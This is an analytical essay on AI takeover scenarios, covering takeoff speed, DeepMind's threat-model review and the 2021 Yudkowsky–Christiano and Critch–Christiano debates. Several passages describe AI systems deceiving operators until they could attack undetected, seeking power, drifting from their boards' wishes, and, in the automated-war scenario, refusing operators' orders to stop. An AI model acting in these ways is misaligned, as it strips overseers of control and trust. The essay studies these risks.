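|---|---|---|
| Fast | Brain in a box | Flash economy |
| Slow | Soft takeoff with one winner | What failure looks like, parts 1 and 2; Another (outer) alignment failure story; Production Web |

Four of the five slow scenarios and one of the two fast ones have many AI systems, so takeoff speed is somewhat correlated with the number of actors. The exceptions exist because Kokotajlo and Critch wanted to show that other combinations were possible. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a newer scenario from AI Futures Project, has several competing AIs. It says that its course depends more on the speed of takeoff than on the timing, and that a fast takeoff is highly plausible.

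Every scenario in the set contains misaligned AI, whatever its speed, because the set covers only AI takeovers. Clarke and Martin define a takeover as a scenario in which AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. This definition excludes the flash war and any version of gradual disempowerment in which every AI faithfully serves its user. The set therefore includes few scenarios, fast or slow, that a purely structural pessimist would fear.

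Martin's follow-up shows how hard it is to keep misalignment out of a takeover story. In automated war, one of several new scenarios he invented, armies use AI that pursues its operators' goals well. The AIs misjudge each other's intentions and their own chances of winning, which leads to arms races and then to destructive wars. But to explain why the operators don't order the AIs to stop, Martin has to add that the AIs would refuse, which is a failure of intent alignment.

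Competition varies with speed, as Martin's point about slow catastrophes implies. Clarke and Martin also found that, among slow scenarios where developers reward the wrong thing, those in which AI has worse goals require stronger competition. In part 1 of *What failure looks like*, AI pursues a fairly rich picture of what people want, so there are few alarming accidents and people have little reason to stop. In the Production Web, AI pursues only output, so accidents should be more frequent and more serious, and the pressure to carry on must be very strong.

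The two causes work together in most of the slow scenarios. People die in the Production Web both because developers trained AI to maximize production and because any company that trained its AI differently would have gone out of business. Critch gives both explanations and compares them to describing the human body through chemistry or through biology. He thinks improving the AI systems' preferences and reducing the competitive pressure are both valuable, and arguably both necessary. Classifying the Production Web as technical or structural is largely a choice of emphasis, and the 2021 debate between Critch and Christiano was partly about that choice.

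### DeepMind's classification

*Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), by safety researchers at Google DeepMind, covers a larger set of ten scenarios in which misaligned AI leads to existential catastrophe. It groups them by technical cause and by path to catastrophe, and doesn't use speed as a category.

The technical causes resemble outer and inner misalignment. In *specification gaming*, developers reward behaviour they shouldn't. In *goal misgeneralization*, AI behaves well in training but competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The path to catastrophe is either *misaligned power-seeking*, in which AI gathers power to serve its own goals, or the *interaction of multiple systems*, in which people depend on many AI systems whose combined effects they can't easily stop.

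Eight of the ten accounts, including both slow and fast ones, lead to catastrophe through misaligned power-seeking. Part 2 of *What failure looks like* is a slow example, and the "sharp left turn" described by the alignment researcher Nate Soares is a sudden one. In Soares's account, an AI becomes capable enough to threaten the whole world almost single-handedly, just as the methods for controlling its goals stop working.

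The other two accounts, Critch's and part 1 of *What failure looks like*, involve the interaction of multiple systems. Both are slow in DeepMind's researchers' summaries, although the summary of Critch leaves out the flash economy. This gives some support to a weak version of the claim, that structural accounts are usually slow, but many slow accounts are not structural. But even these two have specification gaming as their technical cause, which is unsurprising in a review of threats from misaligned AI.

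Part 1 of Christiano's account might also belong outside the multiple-systems group. DeepMind's researchers found its original text ambiguous about whether the AI systems seek power, and noted that Christiano's later comments suggest he imagined that they do. They analysed a version without power-seeking because it differed most from the other accounts and because many people read part 1 that way. If they had followed Christiano's comments instead, Critch's account might have been the only one left in the group.

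### Interpretation and belief

Other classifications also depend on who makes them. DeepMind's researchers attribute one scenario, in which an AI tampers with the sensor that measures its reward, to specification gaming. *cheat sheet of ai x risk* classes it as closer to goal misgeneralization. Clarke and Martin first thought Christiano's 2021 story needed somewhat more competitive pressure than part 1 of *What failure looks like*, or else faster progress. In the follow-up nine days later, Martin thought it assumed less pressure, because people in the story cooperate so much on fixing faults. Small differences in the last column of the first table therefore deserve little weight.

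Even classifying a scenario correctly wouldn't show what its author expects to happen. People write scenarios to make a danger concrete or to challenge an assumption, and may choose an unlikely one. Christiano describes *Another (outer) alignment failure story* as a world in which alignment is harder than he expects, society handles AI more competently than he expects, and the outcome is worse than he expects. He places it at about the 10th to 20th percentile in each respect. If the three were independent, fewer than one future in a hundred would be that unusual in all three ways.

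He has said separately that his median expectation is for people to solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a recorded discussion, he says that in the most likely risk scenarios, very few people understand the most important domains. That resembles his 2021 story but leaves open how much competition is to blame.

Kokotajlo's published scenario is a poor guide to his forecast. By January 2021, when he wrote his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he no longer thought the most plausible catastrophe was a single AI pulling ahead of the rest. He thought it was perhaps a version of part 2 of *What failure looks like*. He told a commenter that he pictured powerful AI systems deciding it was time to defect, then joining forces to overthrow the human order in something like a coup. He had changed his mind about how many AI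 systems would take over, but he still expected the catastrophe to come from AI with the wrong goals.

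## The 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagree in the best-known dispute about takeoff speed, yet both consider technical alignment central to the danger. The common explanation predicts this for Yudkowsky, who expects a fast takeoff, but not for Christiano, who expects a slow one. The records of their September 2021 debate also show what other participants expected to follow from a fast or slow takeoff.

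The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, hosted the conversations in its chatrooms and began publishing the almost unedited transcripts in November 2021. According to MIRI, the series opened on 5 September with a discussion of why Yudkowsky considers alignment so hard. He spoke with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful about alignment, and Nate Soares moderated. When they met again on 14 September, Ngo asked Yudkowsky for his biggest disagreement with *Takeoff speeds*, the 2018 essay in which Christiano proposed his growth test.

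Yudkowsky spent the rest of the afternoon and much of the evening writing objections to the essay, section by section. Christiano joined later that night, and they argued for two hours. Ajeya Cotra, the researchers Carl Shulman and Rohin Shah, the investor Jaan Tallinn and several others took part in later conversations or added written comments.

### Christiano's argument for a gradual takeoff

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of almost any technology is easier to make than the technology itself. If the worse version is nearly as valuable and many people are trying to build it, someone will build it first. He therefore expects someone to have an AI that could transform the economy before anyone has one that could take over the world.

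Christiano's essay applies this to investment. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could almost certainly have made it worthwhile to spend half that amount on a weaker AI and collect six months of enormous profits. As AI becomes more valuable, more people work on it and use up the easy improvements. He expected the industry to have invested trillions of dollars in research by the time AI became dangerous, which would make it very hard for one project to leap ahead.

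Christiano reasoned in the same way about AI that improves AI. He expected that at some point AI would make the whole field progress twice as fast. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, they would all fit into two years, so his gradual takeoff could end very abruptly. But he thought AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, while doublings still took around a year. He saw no reason why it should overtake them only once it could double its ability in ten seconds. If some system could become superintelligent in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and the earlier one would have got there first.

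### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky's main counterexample is human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the components of a human brain, but they have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. Natural selection shaped our ancestors' brains for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and those brains can also do nuclear physics. Yudkowsky concludes that a fairly small change in design can produce a mind that can solve a vastly wider range of problems, and that AI developers could come across such a change too.

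Christiano answered in his essay that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness. A trait that is not being selected for can change very quickly once selection happens to favour it. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expected any very useful ability to appear early, in a weak form. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was explaining away the most relevant case and then treating smooth progress as the default without arguing for it.

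Ngo developed Christiano's answer in a paper he shared on 25 September. He attributed the human advantage to bigger brains, instincts that help children learn language and imitate others, and a rich culture to learn from. AI learns from human culture from the beginning, so culture can't supply a sudden gain later. Shulman replied that other abilities might supply one. A mind that makes fewer errors at each step, for example, can follow much longer chains of reasoning. On a task with 100 steps, cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% per step raises the chance of a flawless result from less than 1% to 37%.

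Yudkowsky also argued that steady improvement can cross a threshold. In a nuclear reactor, the chain reaction grows or dies out depending on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If 1,000 neutrons each produce 0.999 successors, practically none remain after 10,000 generations, but if each produces 1.001, there are about 22 million. He expects self-improving AI to have a similar threshold.

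Another threshold concerns deception. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would do nothing suspicious, because its operators would catch it, but an AI that was certain it could hide everything could attack. The AI's behaviour might therefore change suddenly even if its ability to hide grew smoothly. This matters for the common explanation because people would then get no warnings even if takeoff were slow.

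Yudkowsky's third objection was that markets often miss what is coming. Following the investor Peter Thiel, he called a valuable fact that almost nobody knows a "secret". The Wright brothers built their aeroplane while most of the money for transport research went elsewhere. Several small groups were working on game-playing programs before DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players, but no other team of DeepMind's size and with a large company's computing power was trying to build such a system. As Yudkowsky understood Christiano's view, nobody could spend a billion dollars on the approach that leads to powerful AI before anyone else had spent a hundred million.

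Christiano replied that AlphaGo made a big jump because a large laboratory had entered a field of individual programmers. He didn't expect that to happen again in an industry spending trillions. But he said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if investment rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a year. His prediction of a smooth takeoff therefore depends on how people invest as well as on how AI works.

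The record of past technology partly supports both sides. AI Impacts found ten large, well-supported jumps in 38 technological trends, but it had deliberately looked for trends that might contain them. A reader who tried to correct for this put the rate at 24%. Shah thought the figure for AI should be lower, perhaps 5%, because nothing in AI resembled the entirely new physics behind the atomic bomb. The evidence from Go is also ambiguous. Tallinn understood that the programs' ratings had risen fairly smoothly, but Yudkowsky asked why, if so, expert forecasters had given AlphaGo only a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol. He also admitted that the one game AlphaGo lost to Lee was the best argument he knew for a relatively slow takeoff.

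### The search for a bet

Yudkowsky had said that events kept surprising people like Christiano. Christiano replied that anyone who says this should make predictions in advance, and the two looked for something to bet on.

Christiano expected Codex, an early AI programming assistant, to earn less than $10 million a year at first and then to double its income every year. Yudkowsky wouldn't have been very surprised if Codex had stagnated for five years, or if it had leapt ahead and most programmers had adopted it within two. Towards the end of the conversation, Christiano said the main thing he had learned was that Yudkowsky thought regulation and general sluggishness would probably prevent a company from coming from nowhere with a hugely profitable AI, but that one might still come from nowhere with an AI that could end the world. Much of their disagreement therefore had no consequences they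 could observe before such an AI appeared.

The bet they settled on came out of an exchange in November 2021 and was about whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), and Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. The stake was credibility. If an AI won gold, an observer who had trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, because he had given that outcome twice the probability. If not, the observer should favour Christiano by 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. Christiano soon added that people could reasonably adjust their views much less, since neither man had studied the question carefully.

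In the comments under that post, Christiano also offered a bet on economic growth. He gave a more than 25% chance that, before 2045, automation would make the economy grow by over 10% a year for four consecutive years. Yudkowsky could hardly have won this bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

Before the last eligible Olympiad, Christiano told traders on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that the AI had to exist before the contest took place. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's July 2025 gold, and OpenAI reported the same score, so Yudkowsky won on Christiano's terms.

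Yudkowsky's win was weak evidence about takeoff. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the year's questions happened to suit AI. Both companies' systems solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. The sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved at the time. Christiano had said in advance that he would change his mind less if AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems. Yudkowsky had also thought a gold medal was less likely than not. The bet had nothing to do with alignment, so neither result could have shown whether beliefs about takeoff speed affect where people locate catastrophe.

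### The shape of possible minds

Four days after the debate, Tallinn suggested that the main crux was the shape of the space of possible minds and what that implies for takeoff. He described Yudkowsky as believing that this space contains a pit. In this view, an AI can improve for some time without much happening, but once it gets close enough to a certain kind of general intelligence, it falls in and keeps improving until it is superintelligent. Tallinn thought Christiano, Ngo and others might accept that the pit exists but expect the descent to be slow and messy, with many opportunities to steer.

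Yudkowsky liked the image and added to it. He was fairly comfortable with the slide towards the edge taking months or even a couple of years, but he did not expect the fall to take years. Tallinn was less sure that the edge was so sharp. He noted that humans seem to have been standing on it for at least ten thousand generations, and that even John von Neumann, whose intelligence he found extraordinary, did not take over the world.

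Yudkowsky's view of minds also supports his pessimism about alignment. He believes solving hard problems involves searching through possible courses of events for ones that lead to a desired result. He calls this *consequentialism*, and thinks an AI that is good at it will by default be good at pursuing goals in the real world, including goals its makers never intended. He compared separating problem-solving ability from the ability to pursue real-world goals to training an AI to drive red cars superbly but not blue ones.

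Ngo doubted that reasoning and pursuing goals were so closely connected. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, could do some reasoning without seeming to pursue goals. He thought humans want power largely because they evolved in groups where power was worth having. Evolution did very little to prepare human brains for science, so building an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier than building one equally good at taking over the world. The scientific AI might help people solve alignment before anyone built a more dangerous one.

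Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He thought an AI with the general ability of a "village idiot" would probably be safe if its developers trained it only on subjects like mathematics. He was more worried about an AI at Einstein's level, and he didn't think safe mathematics would be enough. In his view, the first developers of powerful AI would have between three months and two years before too many others could build it. In that time they would have to use their AI for a *pivotal act*, something drastic enough to stop anyone from destroying the world. His example, which he said he did not plan to carry out, was to build tiny self-copying machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI.

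Yudkowsky didn't believe an AI could do anything that powerful without being dangerous. When he and Ngo looked for a dividing line, Yudkowsky proposed the task of making two strawberries identical down to their cells. He expected the first AI that could do this to be able to end the world as well.

This argument is about how capable an AI must be before it becomes dangerous, and it would make sense at any takeoff speed. But if AI is useful and still safe across a wide range of ability, a slow takeoff might give people years to learn from it. If that range is as narrow as Yudkowsky thinks, even fairly slow progress could carry AI across it before people learn much.

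Yudkowsky's belief about minds therefore gives him reasons to expect both a sudden takeoff and a severe alignment problem, so he could hold both expectations without inferring one from the other. Ngo's milder view of minds likewise supports both a gradual takeoff and an easier technical problem. Learning about a chip shortage, for example, could change someone's forecast of takeoff speed without giving them a reason to change their view of minds.

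### Whether alignment generalizes as well as ability

According to MIRI, the last conversation in the series, between Shah and Yudkowsky in November, was about why alignment might generalize less readily than capability. An AI generalizes when it applies what it learned in training to new situations. If its abilities carry over but its good behaviour doesn't, it becomes more powerful but is no longer safe.

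Yudkowsky had explained how this might happen in comments to Tallinn in September. Suppose developers notice an AI planning to deceive them and train it to stop. The training may teach it only a shallow lesson, such as avoiding the kinds of plan they can recognize. Meanwhile, they are also training it to solve difficult problems, and the general method it learns works even in areas where it has had no practice. When it starts to design molecular machines, for example, it can still plan extremely well, and it may find bad plans that the developers can't recognize.

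Yudkowsky predicted that developers who kept trying different fixes would eventually find one that seemed to work even on harder problems, and that this fix would then fail on an AI capable of killing them. This resembles the case Martin considered most dangerous, in which fixes work only on weaker systems. A ten-year takeoff would give developers more time to study the problem, but also more chances to choose a fix that only appeared to work.

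Ngo's hope that the technical problem might be easier depends partly on building an AI whose abilities also generalize less widely. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI might be equally bad at applying its lessons about good behaviour to new areas, and that developers can't safely practise on tasks where one failure would kill everyone.

### What the participants said depended on speed

The debate contains some direct support for the common explanation. At the end of the 14 September conversation, Ngo said that the crux had "to a surprising extent, hinged on this question of takeoff speeds". Soares offered an explanation that accounts for much of the reason. In his account, Ngo pictured governments dealing with powerful AI after a century's worth of progress in ten years, when everyone would be much richer and there would have been a couple of warning shots. Yudkowsky pictured governments facing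 it "the day after tomorrow", in a world much like that of 2021, where chatbots held humanlike conversations but there had been no warning shots.

Soares also thought much of Ngo's hope depended on a long period when AI was capable but not yet dangerous, so that people could learn to align it in practice and perhaps use it to protect themselves. So for Ngo, a slower takeoff would give researchers more experience and governments more reason to act.

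But a belief can change someone's estimate of the odds of survival without changing their view of what would kill people. Ngo wrote on 25 September that most of his probability of catastrophe came from AI trained by open-ended reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for achieving long-term goals in complicated environments. He thought this kind of AI was a long way off, partly because real-world feedback takes so long to collect, and he expected simpler kinds to change the world first. His relatively slow forecast affected when he expected the danger and how well prepared he thought people would be, but he still expected the danger to come mainly from a technical source, the way developers train AI.

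Yudkowsky considered at least two slow-takeoff scenarios and thought everyone would die in both. In one, persuasive but fairly crude AI convinces voters to allow open borders and more housing, and the world economy doubles over four years before anyone builds the AI that ends the world. In another, which is close to Christiano's picture, there are no secrets, many companies improve AI through lots of small steps, and everyone knows which direction to go.

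That makes takeoff speed an unlikely crux for him, at least by his own account. He could be wrong about what would change his mind, especially as he was answering a hypothetical question about a world he did not expect. But his argument doesn't need a fast takeoff. If AI that can do anything decisive is dangerous by default, and training for good behaviour fails to generalize, reaching that capability gradually leads to the same technical failure.

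Yudkowsky treated competition as a deadline. He said that people can't get certain dangerous things right on the first try, or before easier versions of the technology spread. If one group noticed that its AI was plotting and stopped, he expected another to go ahead. He said that people would be vastly safer if only two decision-makers could ever build powerful AI, but he still put their chance of survival at no more than 50%. He thus saw a severe technical problem even with most of the competition removed, which is good evidence that he is a technical pessimist for reasons other than the speed of takeoff.

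Christiano said much less about the cause of catastrophe in these conversations. He and Yudkowsky argued about what happens before superintelligent AI arrives, which Christiano's 2018 essay describes as the main disagreement. Christiano never said that a gradual takeoff made alignment a minor problem or shifted the danger to competition. He said he cared a lot about the last six months before the end of the world, when he expected the situation to be clearer. His published scenarios are better evidence of his view of the cause, and the failure to solve intent alignment is central to them.

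A week after the 14 September conversation, Shah wrote that Yudkowsky's point about regulation had made him expect a fast takeoff, in Christiano's sense, somewhat more than before. He wasn't sure how much this changed his probability of doom. He then noticed that Christiano's definition fitted the case badly, because people might die before output ever doubled in a year, so he said instead that he now expected less AI to be in use before the dangerous kind appeared. This is a smaller test because the shift was modest, and Shah didn't mention any change in where he located catastrophe.

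These people all came to discuss the technical difficulty of alignment with one of its best-known advocates, so we can't tell from them how common their combination of views is. But their example shows that a person can expect a slow takeoff, think carefully about its consequences, and still worry mainly about alignment.

### Cooperation between the United States and China

The attention Ngo gave to governments is the best evidence for a link between slow takeoff and structural concerns. He argued that problems become easier to understand and solve as they get closer, and he expected increasingly convincing examples of misaligned AI to appear before a catastrophe. Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a reader's summary, reconstructs the reasoning Ngo left partly implicit, which is that a continuous takeoff produces these examples and they persuade governments to act. Ngo thought Yudkowsky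 expected little of governments partly because he expected a faster takeoff than Ngo did, and partly because he had a lower opinion of their competence.

Ngo compared possible AI policies with past efforts to judge what governments might achieve, though he called his estimates wild speculation. He guessed that the United States and China could stop any other country from becoming a leader in AI with about as much competent effort as it took to ban chemical and biological weapons. Banning AI above a certain level of autonomy might take as much competent effort as the fight against climate change, and a joint American and Chinese AI project might take as much as the Apollo programme.

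Yudkowsky thought the comparison with chemical weapons was badly wrong, because few people liked those weapons and nobody was making a fortune from them, whereas many countries profit from AI. He thought stopping those countries would take an effort closer to that of the First World War, including military threats against allies. Shulman agreed that an AI ban would be much harder, and added that the ban on biological weapons had failed, since the Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

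But Shulman also pointed out that the most advanced chips come from a single global supply chain, which depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. If powerful AI needs large numbers of these chips, a few governments could control it by controlling the chip supply. Yudkowsky changed his mind somewhat, and agreed it sounded reasonable that the rest of the world would fail to replace ASML and its suppliers within two years but would succeed within ten.

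Those two figures suggest that a slow takeoff would give governments longer to reach an agreement but also require them to maintain it for longer. A restriction on chips that lasts two to ten years could cover the whole of a short takeoff if governments had imposed it beforehand. In a takeoff lasting a decade, other countries might have time to build their own supply chain and start competing again.

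By the end of his paper, Ngo had raised his estimate of the overall risk because he now thought the policies he had listed required too much competent effort to justify his original optimism about governing AI. He found Yudkowsky's case about consequentialism less convincing than he had expected. The argument that changed his estimate was about coordination, and he reported no change in his view of takeoff speed.

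## The 2021 debate between Critch and Christiano

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about takeoff speed, but both worried mainly about alignment. Earlier in 2021, Christiano and Andrew Critch had disagreed about where catastrophe would come from and said very little about how fast takeoff would be.

Critch and Christiano argued in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, mostly about the Production Web, Critch's slow scenario in which automated companies come to trade with each other at people's expense. Both were discussing the same gradual takeoff, with the same large set of actors, so different forecasts of speed can't explain why they disagreed about what goes wrong in it. They differed over whether aligned AI would solve coordination problems on people's behalf, how much of a competitive disadvantage it is to preserve human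 values, whether alignment is a matter of degree, and which research topics companies will work on anyway.

### Why aligned companies would harm their owners

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the AI systems in Critch's stories fail in the ordinary way, because they aren't aligned with their own users. Critch asked which decision showed this and offered to explain how a well-aligned system could have made it.

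Christiano questioned several parts of the Production Web scenario. Each company in it roughly maximizes production in its industry, and he asked why a company would have that goal if its AI were aligned with its shareholders. He argued that an aligned company would also automate everything and join the same network of trade, but would eventually use the proceeds as its owners wished. He asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading. He also expected that if food and oxygen were running out, aligned AI would work as hard to secure them as to build factories.

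Another commenter pointed out that companies don't serve their shareholders perfectly even now. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where a shareholder lives, or by ruining another company that shareholder owns shares in. These failures are real, but they don't explain why an AI that was trying to help the shareholders would let them die.

Critch answered with a story in which an AI chief executive at first meets regularly with its board, whose comments keep it closer to what the board wants. The board then notices that the meetings slow the company down and tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to strike a deal, partly because of antitrust law. In this account the AI follows instructions, and the failure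 is in the bargaining between boards.

Christiano wrote that an AI that keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting further from what the board really wants is "a paradigm example of being misaligned". He expected the same result if researchers made no progress on alignment and companies put existing machine learning systems in charge. In his view, an AI that does good things only when people can check, while understanding that its actions will kill them, is the central case that alignment research is meant to prevent.

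Christiano has the stronger argument. Competition explains why nobody checks on the AI, but not why an unchecked AI would do harm. A loyal employee doesn't normally start working against the company because a manager cancels the weekly meeting. Critch's story is more convincing if the AI is trying to help but can't tell what the board would say. The question then is how much guidance the AI needs.

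One commenter suspected that the disagreement came from different expectations about how hard it would be to bring an AI back into line. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, the AI was only slightly misaligned to begin with. If it takes a significant part of the effort that went into training the AI, Christiano's description fits better. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as AI became more capable, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but thought companies would drop them anyway.

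Critch saw some hope that institutions and oversight could keep slightly misaligned AI in check indefinitely. Christiano explained why he doubted this in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). Once AI does almost all the work, he said, the situation is less like having one bad employee than like having ten bad employees for every human. People could in principle arrange society so that those employees never got their way, but his best guess was that the more numerous side would get its way.

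### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch thought part of the trouble was that Christiano used "aligned" as a yes-or-no label. Critch prefers to treat alignment as a quantity that research can increase but never perfect, and considers it dangerous to round a number close to 1 up to 1. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives almost 0, whereas 1 would stay at 1. An AI that gets each decision right with a probability of 99.99% will make about a hundred mistakes in a million decisions.

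Whether a hundred mistakes matter depends on how bad they are and whether anyone corrects them. Critch's multiplication describes cases where a single error is fatal or errors build on each other. It doesn't describe a company that can apologize and repair the damage, which an AI that wants to help would presumably try to do.

Christiano accepted that alignment is a matter of degree, and thought even a single scale was too simple. But he said the AI systems in the Production Web know they could do something much better for their owners and don't care, which puts them very low on any scale. In his view, the story is risky exactly to the extent that the systems are misaligned.

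A commenter tried to build a case in which nearly aligned systems still cause a disaster. In it, two AIs each give 90% of their weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources. Training has taught them to settle into a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour. If the only equilibrium is ruthless competition, they could make the Earth uninhabitable even though both would rather not.

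The commenter had doubts about this case too, because an AI built to act as people would approve wouldn't follow such a strategy, and an AI that is bad at bargaining might also be bad at acquiring resources. The case is easier to believe with thousands of competing AIs than with two, because each of the thousands adds only a little to the damage and can gain something by carrying on, while one of two AIs could save half the planet by stopping.

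### Whether honest advisers would be enough

Carl Shulman made the strongest argument that intent alignment would prevent the catastrophe Critch described. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion a year, and China produced more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons.

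Shulman argued that if leaders had superintelligent advisers aligned at least well enough not to lie to them about a coming extermination, the advisers would warn them that unregulated AI was going to kill them and everyone else in their countries. The advisers would also help each government find and stop any domestic company whose AI threatened it. Shulman thought the few powers that matter could reach an agreement, and could sacrifice a lot for safety while staying ahead of smaller powers. He expected leaders to act more as they had over nuclear war than over climate change, because their own lives would be at stake.

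Shulman called competition the main reason that people would give badly aligned AI enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. But he thought reasonably effective intent alignment would remove most of the risk, and he found it very hard to see how Critch's stories could happen without an extreme failure of alignment in both companies and governments.

He allowed for two ways he could be wrong. The United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with honest advice, though he thought they probably wouldn't. The balance of power might also change if AI let tiny firms and countries match the superpowers, or build weapons of mass destruction, before the superpowers could stop them. Takeoff speed matters indirectly to the second possibility, since a long takeoff might give more groups time to catch up.

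Others wondered why the AIs couldn't arrange the agreement themselves. If one AI chief executive can see that the race between companies will end badly, so can the rest, and each could take a plan for slowing down to its board and then to its competitors. Kosoy thought people with aligned AI could ask it to design more cooperative AI. Even uncooperative systems would have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw a small chance that others would do the same.

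Christiano agreed with Critch that an aligned AI isn't automatically good at bargaining. In a later exchange with Critch, a commenter added that even safe AI couldn't solve the bargaining problem for people if it was bad at bargaining, which might be partly philosophical. This is a serious gap in the argument, because an AI can be excellent at engineering and honest with its user but still judge poorly what terms two rivals should accept.

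Critch did not want to rely on AI to fix this later. He thought aligning AI with individual users would amplify everyone's power to act, which might only bring a destructive outcome sooner. He preferred to build AI so that outsiders could see from the start what it was doing and whether it was fair. Otherwise, he expected people to fight over those questions.

### A flash war between well-meaning systems

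One commenter offered Shulman a version of the flash war, Critch's story of automatic retaliation, with hardly any misalignment. Governments hand most military decisions to AI because they mistakenly believe it is extremely competent. The AI sincerely advises them to threaten instant retaliation and convinces them this won't lead to catastrophe. Something then triggers the retaliation. The war moves too quickly for people to intervene, or they decide that the AI is still their best hope of winning, and the two sides fight until humanity dies out or civilization permanently collapses. Everyone, including the AI, is trying to do what is best for their own side.

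Shulman doubted that leaders would hand over control so completely and irreversibly to systems that were so incompetent. He expected that an AI powerful enough for nuclear weapons to launch without human direction would not be awful at forecasting the risk. He thought bargaining could still break down and destroy both sides, but that this shouldn't surprise leaders on average, because they should already have the AI's estimate of how likely it was.

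The commenter was less sure. Leaders might see that AI outperforms them in many fields and wrongly assume it does in this one too, and competition might rush them into using it before testing it properly. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Once a war had started, leaders might also fear that taking back control would put them at a disadvantage.

This is the most convincing counterexample to the idea that intent alignment is enough, since all the AI systems in it are intent-aligned. It requires a period in which AI is good enough at other things for leaders to trust it with weapons but not good enough to predict the consequences of its own advice. A slow takeoff might make that period longer. But better research on what AI can and can't do would also help, so even this case isn't purely a failure of institutions.

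### Critch's probabilities

Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that American and Chinese cultures would avoid a race to the bottom over human control of AI. Shulman didn't give a figure. Critch put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures gradually giving up control over their technology and its safety until humanity involuntarily went extinct, and no more than about 3% on a unipolar world takeover. He had lowered both estimates significantly over about three years, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were pressing to regulate technology companies.

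The ratio of more than three to one compares many actors with one, not structural causes with technical ones. Shulman noticed this immediately. He thought a robot rebellion might well include software from several companies or countries, so it could fit Critch's description and still be an alignment failure. Several companies might each release misaligned AI because it was cheaper, or a fault in one leading company's software might spread to the others.

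A separate comment is better evidence that Critch is a structural pessimist. He wrote that problems other than an AI's misalignment with its users or creators made up the largest part of his probability of existential failure. He accepted the term "structural risk" for these problems, but wanted it to cover the internal structure of an AI system as well as the society around it.

Another commenter on Critch's post came close to stating the common explanation. The commenter thought a slower takeoff was safer in general, because a slow catastrophe can happen only if people keep failing to act, but thought it reduced the danger from a single AI much more than the danger from many. To illustrate with invented numbers, a slower takeoff might cut the risk from a single AI from 20% to 2%, and the risk from many AIs from 10% to 5%. Disasters involving many AIs would then be the larger danger, though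 less likely than before.

This is a good reason to expect the number of AIs in a catastrophe to depend on takeoff speed. It is weaker support for the claim about causes, because the same commenter thought that the AI systems in the Production Web were misaligned and that Critch and Christiano disagreed mostly about terminology.

### The cost of preserving human values

Critch and Christiano disagreed more substantially about how competition affects people who care about something besides winning. Critch feared that organizations that aim only to acquire more resources would outcompete those that also want, for example, people to have good relationships with their children. Christiano agreed that competition favors such single-minded organizations but thought the effect was far too slow to matter.

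He gave the example of someone who saves 95% of their income in a world where the average is 99%. He wrote that this person's share of the world will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. This overstates the loss if growth is proportional to saving. In that case, the person's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000 raised to the power of 95/99, or about 6,900. They keep about 69% of their original share, so they lose just under a third.

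The correction strengthens Christiano's argument, because the low saver loses less than he said and still ends up thousands of times richer. But the result depends heavily on how much people save. The last row below uses the current global saving rate of about 25%, which Christiano mentions elsewhere in the discussion.

| Share of income saved | Growth in own wealth | Part of original share kept |
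|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000-fold | 100% |
| 95% | About 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 80% | About 1,700-fold | 17% |
| 50% | About 100-fold | 1% |
| 25% | About 10-fold | 0.1% |

People who kept saving a quarter of their income would become ten times richer but lose nearly all their influence. They could avoid much of that loss by not letting their spending grow with their income. A household that spends three quarters of its income today and never raises its spending would keep about 27% of its original share. Christiano's argument therefore holds if a good life costs a small and shrinking part of people's income, as he expects. He also pointed out that taxes typically move far more than this from high savers to low savers.

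However, the calculation assumes that everyone earns the same return on their savings, and Critch was worried about people who earn more by caring less. Suppose one company grows twice as fast as another because it has stopped checking with its board. When it has grown 10,000-fold, the careful company will have grown only 100-fold, and will have 1% of the share it would have had by keeping pace. Critch agreed that supporting people costs very little in the long run, but he was concerned about the early part of a multipolar takeoff, when ruthless organizations might pull ahead quickly.

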